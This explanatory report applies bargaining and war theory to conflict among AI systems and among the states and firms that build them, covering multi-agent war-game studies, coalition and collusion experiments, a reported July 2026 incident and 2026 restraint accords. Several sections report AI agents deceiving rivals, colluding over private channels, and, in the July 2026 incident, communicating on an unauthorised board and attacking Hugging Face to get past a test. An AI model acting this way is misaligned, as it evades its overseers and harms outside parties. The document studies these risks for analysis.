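Instead of inspection, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend giving AI systems less information about their rivals' capabilities, so that none can be confident an attack would work. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the usual view that information helps prevent war, and explain that the AI systems they consider can't make or keep bargains. Hiding AI systems' strength from one another may be one of the few protections left against war if they can't bargain, but it removes a protection if they can.

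### Merging goals

Two AI systems might make a treaty permanent by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out. Clifton calls this a value handshake. The two systems would have to state their goals precisely enough to combine them, and each would have to check that the successor had the agreed goal before giving up its own power.

If A and B merged, their enemy could no longer tempt either of them with a separate peace. Neither would need to watch for secret talks, and the enemy would have only one opponent to settle with. But neither could leave the war on its own, and in some wars a partner's departure allows the fighting to end, as Britain's did in the War of the Spanish Succession.

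The prospect of a merger could also cause a preventive war. Suppose A, B and C each hold a third of the prize, and C now has a one in three chance of defeating the other two and taking everything. After A and B merge, that chance will fall to one in ten. If war costs each side 0.05, C expects 0.28 from attacking now, but the merged system would never need to leave C more than 0.15. C will therefore attack before the merger unless it can trust a promise of something better.

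A and B could write C's third of the prize into their successor's goal and let C inspect it. All three could also merge, which would end the danger of war among them. But all three would have to agree to that merger, so each could hold out for a larger share of the new goal. Merging therefore makes war less likely among the systems that merge, but possibly more likely with those they leave out.

### Attacks too fast for anyone to join

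Outsiders can deter an attack only if they can intervene before it's over. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine attacks that permanently disable an unprepared rival. If such an attack took minutes, an ally that needed a day to respond could not stop it.

In the first of Gallop's examples, peace was possible only because an attack would bring in the third player. If the attack ends before the third player can join, no peaceful settlement is possible. In Nakao's model, the central actor has more reason to attack one neighbour when it can probably finish before the other neighbour is ready. Faster attacks should therefore make wars more likely to start, though each war would have less time to spread.

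This requires attacks to be faster than the response to them. An attacker would also have to disable its victim's backups and computers in many places, which could take much longer than breaking into one network. And outsiders could respond faster by programming their systems to join the fight automatically. That would restore deterrence, but also the danger that one mistake sets off a chain of promises.

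People would struggle to correct such mistakes. Goldstein expects faster decisions to produce more errors, and Hammond and colleagues warn that people have less chance to react when agents move quickly. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses when interacting systems start to behave dangerously, which would also give outsiders time to respond.

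### Recovering before a bystander can strike

AI systems might recover from a war faster than states because software is easy to copy, though no source cited here makes this argument. States may need years to replace the soldiers and equipment they lose. If a war between AI systems destroyed software but spared the computers, the winner might restore itself from backups within hours. A bystander would then gain little by waiting for the two sides to exhaust each other.

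In the earlier example, A and B preferred a wider range of settlements to war because the winner might lose part of the prize to C. If the winner recovers at once, the range shrinks back and that protection is gone. A and B can still settle if they know everything about each other, but private information becomes more likely to lead to war. When B didn't know whether A was strong or weak, it made the safe offer only if C could take more than a fifth of the winner's prize. If attacking costs C 0.1, B returns to the low offer and accepts an even chance of war when the winner's recovery cuts C's chance of beating it below 0.3.

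A bystander that can't profit from a war has no reason to fund or prolong one, but it may have a reason to join early. If the winner can take over the loser's computers and run more copies of itself on them, it comes out of the war stronger, so the bystander does better to fight while the other two are still fighting each other.

All of this depends on what the fighting destroys. If it destroys chips or power stations, the winner can recover only as fast as someone can replace them, and a system whose own hardware is intact can again gain by waiting.

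## What have tests and incidents with several AI systems shown?

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems behave in conflicts, mostly by having language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, play games. Some of the best-known tests have only two players. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the strategist Kenneth Payne put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash through simulated nuclear crises with more than 300 turns. All three models readily crossed the nuclear threshold, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). Each crisis is between two fictional nuclear powers, as Payne explains in *Shall we play a game?* (2026). Even when the crisis is about a crumbling alliance, no model plays the allies, so they can't join the war or make a separate peace.

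Research on price collusion has the same limit. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) builds on an experiment by Fish and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in a market with only two firms.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had eight AI agents play different countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five models Rivera's team tested escalated at first, whether the simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or neither. None de-escalated later. A 2025 study found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including o1 and o3-mini, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). These results don't show whether the presence of other countries made escalation more likely, or whether the agents kept their alliances.

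### War games with changing alliances

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on alliances, using a four-player game loosely based on the board game Risk. Each player has a secret goal of capturing two particular regions of the map, and the first to succeed wins. Players can negotiate in private, send each other troops and break any deal they make.

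The AI players used six models from three developers, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Forty people played 82 games, with three AI opponents in each game, and AI players then replayed the same starting positions without humans. The humans won 41.5 percent of their games. AI players in the humans' seats won 22 percent on average, though Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 percent.

The researchers then barred one AI player from negotiating while its rivals could still talk to each other. Over 162 starting positions, that player's win rate fell from 22.2 to 12.3 percent. The drop is consistent with coalitions mattering, but it is only indirect evidence of blocking coalitions, because the rivals might have combined against the player or simply helped each other more.

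Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe before the First World War. Players negotiate, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. A player often needs another's support to win a battle. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played the game about as well as people do, but Meta had trained it on records of human games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models that had no special training for the game. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally scored higher, and OpenAI's o3 came first, just ahead of Kimi-K2.

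Negotiation didn't help o3 much. It outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when nobody could talk, but by only 0.65 when everyone could, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's earlier model o1 also did worse at Diplomacy once players could negotiate. The paper's explanation is that the volume of messages overwhelmed o1.

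These results seem to conflict with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that negotiation helped, but the experiments restricted talking differently. Nobody could talk in the Diplomacy comparisons, whereas only one player was silent in the four-player game. A strong player may do well when nobody can talk and still suffer from being the only one who can't.

Both games reward conquest, and no more than one player can win outright. Unlike actors in the bargaining model, players therefore have no reason to prefer a stable division of the map to further fighting. Because war in these games isn't a failure to find a settlement, the games can only test how coalitions form and break when everyone expects to fight.

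### Do AI players keep their promises?

Several of these experiments recorded whether players kept their promises. *SocialGym* (2026) adds results from games in which players vote each other out, as in the TV show *Survivor*. The table gives its figures for GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, three of the models it tested.

| Experiment | Who made the promise | What they promised | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
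| O'Neill and colleagues | Humans | Any agreement | 65% |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Average AI player | Any agreement | 70% |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any agreement | 78% |
| Duffy and colleagues | Four models | Neutrality | 70–90% |
| Duffy and colleagues | Four models | Not to attack, or to protect | 51–81% |
| Duffy and colleagues | Four models | A joint attack | 22–40% |
| Duffy and colleagues | Four models | Support for another power | 24–34% |
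| *SocialGym* | Three models | Loyalty to an ally | 83–98% |
| *SocialGym* | Three models | A joint vote | 81–92% |

The large differences probably come more from the kind of promise than from the models' character. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and many weaker models ordered their units to stay put more than half the time. Supporting another power in Diplomacy requires a valid order for the right unit, which these models often failed to write. Duffy and colleagues counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of the apparent betrayals may have been mistakes. They also used another AI model, GPT-4o, to judge eight games for each model. When they ran it several times on the same 50 messages, its judgments matched 84 percent of the time.

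The Diplomacy results are a better guide to whether an ally would join a war than the voting games are, because helping in Diplomacy uses up a unit's turn, while a player in the voting games only has to name someone. But none of these figures is comparable to the rate at which states honour their alliances, since the players risk nothing outside the game.

O'Neill and colleagues describe humans as significantly less reliable than AI players. Their figures support this when humans are compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the gap between humans and the average AI player could easily be due to chance. Judging by its written reasoning, Gemini sent deceptive messages in 31 percent of its negotiations, compared with 20 percent for the average AI player. A player can therefore keep most of its agreements and still deceive others, for example by hiding its real goal.

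When the researchers told one AI player to deceive others where necessary, it kept fewer agreements but won 32.7 percent of its games instead of 22.2 percent. Only that player changed its behaviour, so it could take advantage of rivals who still trusted it. The result therefore doesn't show that every player would gain by deceiving.

The AI players were also easy to bargain with. They reached a deal in 94 percent of their negotiations, while the paper gives the human rate as 73.5 percent in one place and 83.5 percent in another. The AI players also promised troops to an opponent about six times as often per deal as humans did.

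In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with older models. Groups of three traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. In one version of the game, human groups achieved 59 percent of the possible gains from trade, and AI groups did about as well, with up to 62 percent. GPT-4o made more generous offers than the humans, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted them.

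Generous offers make it easier to reach a settlement, but others can exploit them. An AI player in the four-player war game won 30.9 percent of its games when the researchers simply told it to demand more.

### Combining against a leader or a victim

If players balance against a rising power, they should become more hostile to it as it grows. In the Diplomacy games, growing powers increasingly rated all the others as enemies, while the others' ratings of them stayed more neutral. The others may have been slow to balance. But the ratings may not match how the powers acted, and most of the powers giving them were copies of one small model.

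In one game of Diplomacy, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, and Turkey agreed although it could still have defended itself. Russia then moved against Ankara, and within two game years it had taken Turkey's last supply centre. The game illustrates how a concession can strengthen the other side's next demand, but a single game can't show how often models give in.

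Duffy and colleagues also tested whether one player could split a hostile coalition. They set up a position in which copies of Mistral-Small played the other six powers and all treated Turkey as an enemy. Turkey had one round of talks to improve its relations with them. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. These tactics might fail against a stronger model.

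In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chan (2026) had seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play rival states in ancient China, and studied the orders of the weakest state, Han, most closely. In the 11 control games, only about 4 percent of Han's orders supported another state, and Han never won. More allies might have helped Han, but Chan didn't test this.

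Chan's other experiments show how hard it is to draw general lessons from such games. He gave Han readings from tarot cards or the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination, and different states then tended to win. Qin won five of ten games with tarot and none of ten with the *I Ching*. But the agents carried lessons from one game to the next within each group of ten, so an early accident could have influenced all the later games.

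The voting games give a clearer example of players combining against another player. After one player called on the others to vote someone out, 65 percent of their votes went to that player, compared with 24 percent by chance. When GPT-5-mini made its first call against a player, that player was voted out 69 percent of the time. These models can form a winning coalition quickly, but the rules require them to remove someone, and actors who could live in peace might not form one.

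*Colosseum* (2026) tests whether AI agents form coalitions without being told to. The researchers gave two agents in a cooperating group a private channel and compared the results with those of a group that could talk only in public. The pair gained an advantage with 58 percent of the models when it had no instructions to collude, and with 79 percent when it did.

The first figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The percentages correspond to 11 and 15 out of 19 models. If the private channel had no effect, about half the models would still show some advantage by chance. At least 11 would do so about a third of the time, and at least 15 about 1 percent of the time. In a separate test, a judge looking for collusion flagged only two of the 19 models when they had no instructions to collude. *Colosseum* interprets the gap between two and 11 as hidden collusion, but the models may have colluded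 little.

Fewer studies have examined whether coalitions last or how the power to veto a deal affects bargaining. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 2,400 trials with three models, in which agents sorted themselves into groups. Prompting the agents to evaluate possible coalitions in five steps made the groups significantly more stable. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), GPT-4.1 plays three representatives who choose among eight plans, under majority rule and under unanimity. In 12 of the 18 games, the representatives' interests conflict and only one compromise would benefit everyone. Researchers can use this design to test whether a veto protects the third party or just blocks agreement. But a representative that loses the vote can't start a war, so the game leaves out the threat that makes an armed group a veto player.

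None of these experiments isolates buck-passing or bystander gains. A test of buck-passing would need a common enemy and a burden that falls only on the players who resist that enemy. To test bystander gains, researchers could compare games in which the winner of a fight recovers at once with games in which the winner stays weak.

### Playing a state and pursuing a goal

A model's behaviour in a war game depends heavily on its instructions. The standard prompt in the Diplomacy experiment told each player to achieve "world domination" and to expand aggressively. When the researchers encouraged attacks even more strongly, the share of Mistral-Small's orders for units to stay put fell from 59 to 24 percent. An aggressive move after such a prompt is evidence that the model can follow the prompt, but weak evidence of whether it would start a war for reasons of its own.

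A model's assigned role also affects its behavior. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes research in which models acted most aggressively when they played the United States. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), based on 3,604 simulated games about a dispute over Greenland, cautions that its estimates apply to a model in a particular role, not to any real state.

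Models can behave differently in the same game, so the instructions don't fully explain their behavior. Every's *AI Diplomacy*, an account of an earlier series of Diplomacy games, describes o3 as scheming against other models and Claude as often choosing peace over victory. Training therefore seems to influence how a model pursues the goal it is given. But neither model chose to play or would lose anything if its country disappeared.

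### The July 2026 incident

An incident in July 2026 offers evidence of what AI agents may do when nobody tells them to cooperate. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI began experiments on 8 July that launched tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI meant them to work separately.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These figures come from an investigation that METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, published in August with Redwood Research. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unedited transcripts. OpenAI didn't state in its own report how many agents took part in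 the attack, but it confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agents also divided up the work. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs to others. That agent had taken over when the one that created the board was running out of computing resources. So AI agents can organise a large joint effort without being told to, and the organisation can survive a change of leader. The war games couldn't have shown this, because their rules encourage players to form alliances.

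It is harder to say how likely such coordination is. If "tens of thousands" is accurate, OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, so at most about 6 percent of them used the board. The rest may have ignored it or never found it. There is also no comparison group, such as agents given an easier test in a similar experiment.

About 500 agents used the board but didn't join the attack, and the total doesn't show why. Some may have been buck-passing, since they could have benefited from the attackers' work. Others may have refused to attack, had other jobs or run out of resources.

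The incident also isn't a clear case of AI systems pursuing goals of their own. According to the Washington Examiner, the agents were trying to find a way past the test OpenAI had given them. They chose to do this by working together and attacking an outside company. That choice is alarming for anyone worried about AI systems forming coalitions, but it doesn't show that the agents were seeking power or territory for themselves.

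### Why one developer's agents don't stand in for rivals

The agents in the July incident had little to bargain over, because they were all trying to pass the same kind of test and one agent's success probably did not hurt the others. Rival AI systems might want the same computers or serve companies that compete for the same customers. To cooperate, they would have to agree on how to divide the gains, and each would have to worry that its partners might turn on it afterwards. The coordination on the message board did not test whether agents could solve these problems.

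Similar training may also have helped the agents work together. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites negotiation research in which agents with similar training could settle on related strategies. Agents from different developers might find each other harder to predict. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that using different models doesn't reliably prevent price collusion, though its evidence comes from markets with two firms.

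Sharing a model doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Chan's seven copies of Claude fought one another because he had told them to play rival states. Their goals seem to have mattered more than their shared model, but the experiment had no group of mixed models for comparison.

The four-player war game is closer to bargaining among rivals, because it mixed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. But the players competed only to win a game. A Google model had no reason to favour Google, and it could betray an OpenAI model without consequences for either company. A better test would give agents from different developers lasting interests that conflict, something to lose by fighting, and the option of a settlement that leaves them all better off.

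## Which mechanisms already apply to the states and firms that control AI?

Most writing about AI and war between states focuses on the United States and China. It usually treats the firms that build the systems, the allies that host data centres and the countries that make the chips as part of one side, or leaves them out. Yet several of them would have to agree to any limit on AI development for it to work, and some could gain by refusing.

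### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage any rival that came close to dominating them through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none should race for dominance. The three call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

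The commitment problem that leads to preventive war also gives a state reason to sabotage a rival's AI. Suppose China would keep 0.4 of what it disputes with the United States if their AI stayed roughly level, and nothing if the United States alone got superintelligence. Sabotage works half the time, and China loses 0.15 to retaliation either way. China then expects 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.05 if it attacks and nothing if it doesn't. The United States could promise China 0.2 in return for not attacking, but nobody could make it keep the promise once it had superintelligence.

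Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three steps in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. Delaney notes that the steps aren't fully separate, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

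Delaney also considers how the leader might make its promise believable. The United States could write into its AI's instructions that it must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. This is a version of the readable promises that AI systems might make to each other. It would work only if China could check the instructions, and Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit.

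### What the critics dispute

The threat of sabotage can deter a project only if rivals can see how far it has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress is harder to observe than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI, points out that deterrence also assumes some stage of progress that outsiders can detect and still interrupt in time. A leading project could also add computers a few at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that unclear limits can deter too, and that a rival could start with small attacks to show where its limits are.

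Others doubt that the danger is large enough to provoke an attack. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI will give no country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or block all of its missiles. A nuclear power could therefore fall far behind in AI without being open to invasion. In another chapter, Karl Mueller answers that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear that a rival is about to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike could still start a war.

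Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that preventive war is unlikely overall. They think it is more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Preserving a monopoly should be less worthwhile when there are more followers to stop. Suppose a monopoly is worth 0.5 to the leader, any follower that catches up will end it, and stopping each follower loses the leader 0.2. The leader gains by stopping two followers, but stopping three would lose it 0.6, which is more than the monopoly is worth.

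Supporters of sabotage as deterrence say that the danger critics blame on it would exist anyway. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that the race to superintelligence already gives states reasons to fight, and that a deterrence framework could make those pressures safer. The article seems right about the source of the danger, but it doesn't solve the problem of observation.

### More than one possible saboteur

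Delaney says his reasoning applies to any pair of rivals, and that Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it can't otherwise compete in AI. If Russia had a 30 percent chance of attacking successfully when China didn't, the chance of a successful attack by either country would rise from 60 to 72 percent. With the other two steps unchanged, Delaney's estimate would rise from 25 to 30 percent.

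But a delay helps every rival, while only the attacker faces retaliation. Each therefore has a reason to leave the attack to the other, as in the volunteer's dilemma. If that lowered each country's chance of attacking successfully to 35 percent, the chance of at least one successful attack would be about 58 percent, slightly less than for China alone.

A second possible saboteur also makes it harder to punish the right one. Suppose a saboteur gains 0.2 from a delay and loses 0.5 if the victim retaliates. The threat of retaliation deters it only if its chance of being blamed is above 40 percent. A victim with one rival knows whom to blame for a secret attack, but if there are four equally plausible suspects, each might put its chance of being blamed at 25 percent and attack. Mueller warns that secrecy would undermine threats of punishment in this way. A third state might even hope that the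 United States would blame China, since the third state could gain from a war between them.

Sabotage would also harm countries outside the rivalry. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default among countries, lists destroying chip supply chains among the more extreme forms of attack. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so it could lose its main industry in a contest between two other countries. A saboteur has no reason to consider that loss unless Taiwan or its protector can penalize it.

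### Are the leader's allies safer?

An ally that hosts the leader's data centres may be a more attractive target than the leader. Suppose that a rival gains 0.3 from delaying the leader and would again lose 0.5 if the leader retaliated. If the leader would retaliate with probability 0.8 for an attack on its own soil, the rival's expected loss is 0.4, which exceeds its gain, so it holds back. If that probability falls to 0.4 for an attack on the ally, the expected loss is only 0.2 and the rival attacks. A firmer promise to retaliate would protect the ally better but expose the leader to entrapment, in which it is drawn into a war on the ally's behalf.

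The leader's allies could also be abandoned if it wins the race, because a state with superintelligence might no longer need their armies or bases. Nobody else could protect them then. Fearon's argument is somewhat reassuring for states with nuclear weapons, but much less so for states without them. An ally without nuclear weapons might therefore prefer a slower race even though its own side is ahead.

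### What smaller states can offer or block

The Netherlands has no leading AI developer, but a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A plan to restrict those chips therefore needs Dutch cooperation, and the Netherlands can ask for something in return. Taiwan has similar power through its chip factories. Both would lose much of this power if the larger states learned to make the same things at home.

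Countries that only host data centres have a weaker bargaining position because a developer can go elsewhere. Suppose a data centre abroad is worth 1 to the developer and five countries could host it equally well. No country could demand much on its own. If all five bargained together, they could demand almost the whole 1, but each would be tempted to leave the group and offer to host the data centre for less.

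HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that in November 2026 the United States began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres abroad. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, so the rule mainly burdens other companies that want to build in the five countries.

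China can also put pressure on the same supply chain by restricting exports of raw materials. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The article also describes divisions within the American administration over the chip rules, so in any deal China may get a promise from the president that his own departments are working against.

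### Would a deal between two states last?

Suppose the United States and China are two years ahead of everyone else and agree to work at half speed. A third country that carries on at full speed will catch up in four years. If they stop completely, it will catch up in two. They would then have to bring it into the deal, stop it or give up the deal.

The deal could last longer if followers depend on the leaders. If half of the third country's progress comes from copying what the leaders publish, it slows to three-quarters of its old speed when they slow down, and needs eight years to catch up instead of four. Tighter secrecy would slow it further, but would also make it harder for the two leaders to check on each other.

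The leaders could threaten to sabotage a country that caught up, though each would prefer the other to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and his co-authors would like states to eventually develop superintelligence slowly, under multilateral supervision and with agreed benefits for all. This plan gives latecomers a reason to join, but it also lets any state whose consent the others need hold out for more.

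### Attempts at restraint in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed three steps in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". But according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

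Later that month President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary promises. Each company says it will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members review the results.

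The United States and China agreed in the same week to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ even on what to call the talks. The American name is the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese name is the "AI Dialogue". After the two presidents met again in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

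These proposals need the consent of very different groups, as the table shows.

| Proposal | Who must agree | Who could gain by staying out | What would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in one company | That company | Competitors that avoid the scrutiny | The company's reputation |
| A common pace for the industry | Every leading developer, and probably competition regulators | Any developer that continues at full speed | No mechanism yet |
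| White House accord | The companies that sign | Developers that avoid the expense of audits | Auditors, boards and publicity |
| US–China incident channel | Two governments | Nobody gains much, since it limits nobody | A shared wish to avoid a mistaken war |
| Humans in military decisions | Two governments | A military that lets AI decide faster | No known inspection |

Amodei's first step moved fastest, and it is the only one in the table that a single company can take without anyone else's consent. It could still help with the second, because outside evaluators at every leading company might be able to confirm that all of them had slowed down. Evaluators at only two companies can't do that for the whole industry.

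The accord has more signatories but commits them to less, and it sets no limit on how fast anyone may build. No Chinese developer signed it. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement and doesn't seem to cover the wider industry. Trump called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering giving it legal force.

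By December the companies had agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines make it easier to see who has broken a promise, but a company that misses one faces no consequences unless customers, investors or the government respond.

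The US–China channel suits problems of information. Bessent said it was meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If an AI system attacked Chinese networks without orders, an early American warning might keep China from treating the attack as an act of war. A warning would also be useful if a third country had caused the incident. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message, so the channel helps most when the two governments already have some way to check each other's messages.

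It does nothing about the commitment problem, since neither side has promised to stay level with the other. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed any global regulation that could constrain AI. The promise about military decisions is hard to check, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer has weighed an AI's recommendation or merely approved it. Either side would also lose time by being more careful than the other.

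### Restraint that depends on a lead

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it changed that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A condition like this is reasonable for one company, because if it pauses alone while others are close behind, a less careful developer may take the lead and the pause will have achieved little. But when several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even though they are then under the most pressure to cut corners.

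More competitors make such a lead rarer. Suppose each company is equally likely to be anywhere within a twelve-month range of progress, independently of the others, and the leader will pause only if it is more than three months ahead of the next. The chance of a lead that large is 0.75ⁿ for n companies, which is 56 percent with two companies, 24 percent with five and 6 percent with ten. Real companies copy one another, so they may be even closer together.

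The condition also limits how long the leader can pause. A company six months ahead could stop for three months before its nearest rival came within the limit. The leader has to guess how advanced its rivals are, since they may keep their best models private. If it overestimates them, it may not pause even when its lead is large enough.

Companies could instead promise to pause if the others did. That would remove the fear of falling behind, but it allows two stable outcomes, one in which everybody pauses and one in which everybody waits for somebody else. To get from waiting to pausing, companies need a way to check on their rivals and a common date to pause, and a single important developer can keep the rest from pausing by refusing.

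### The case against slowing down

Hendrycks and his co-authors want to deter a race for dominance, but they reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that militaries want the capabilities that would trigger a moratorium, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

In a chapter in the same collection as Fearon's, Sarah Kreps goes further and argues that the main danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer. If a slow approach takes ten years with a 2 percent risk of war each year, and a fast one takes two years with a 5 percent risk each year, the total risk is about 18 percent for the slow approach and 10 percent for the fast one.

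Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself creates risk, because rivals cut corners on safety and security. If haste raised the yearly risk to 12 percent, the fast approach would be more dangerous, with a total risk of about 23 percent. Kreps's argument also depends on the danger falling once AGI arrives. If Burdette and Demelash are right that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly, some of the most dangerous years could come afterwards.

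A less risky way to avoid a slowdown may be to make attacks less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. In the first example, sabotage was worthwhile for China because it worked half the time. If stronger defences cut that below 37.5 percent, China would do better not to attack. Defences also work against every possible saboteur at once, whereas the United States would have to reassure each rival separately.

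China would still face domination in that case and might look for a more destructive way to prevent it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, which addresses the fear of domination as well as the opportunity. But this again requires promises that both sides can believe.

### Where the comparison with war breaks down

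Unlike states, companies compete under laws that a higher authority can enforce. A court can enforce a contract between two AI developers, and a government can order both to meet the same standard. Even the voluntary accord may have some legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates deceptive practices, which might include advertising audits and then skipping them.

Antitrust law can also block a deal, because competitors that agree to hold back their products may break rules meant to protect customers from such agreements. Baker Botts reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that shut out competitors. Unlike war, competition between companies usually gives customers better and cheaper products, so a joint slowdown doesn't necessarily benefit anyone but the companies.

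In their chapter of the collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for telling military AI apart from civilian AI. Companies would have a commercial motive to join, because members could sell to member governments and keep their access to valuable markets. If compliance took 10 percent of a company's profits, the company would join a cartel that controlled 40 percent of its market, but not one that controlled 5 percent. The cartel would therefore need some large members before it could attract the rest.

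Whether a company expects to gain from a slowdown depends on how much danger it sees in the race. Suppose slowing down would cost each company 0.05 in profit, and a disaster would cost each of them 1. A company that thinks the slowdown would cut the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points expects to gain 0.05. One that thinks the cut would be 2 points expects to lose 0.03, and would sincerely refuse the deal even if enforcement were perfect. The first company could offer the second a side payment of 0.04, but producing evidence that changes the second company's mind might be cheaper.
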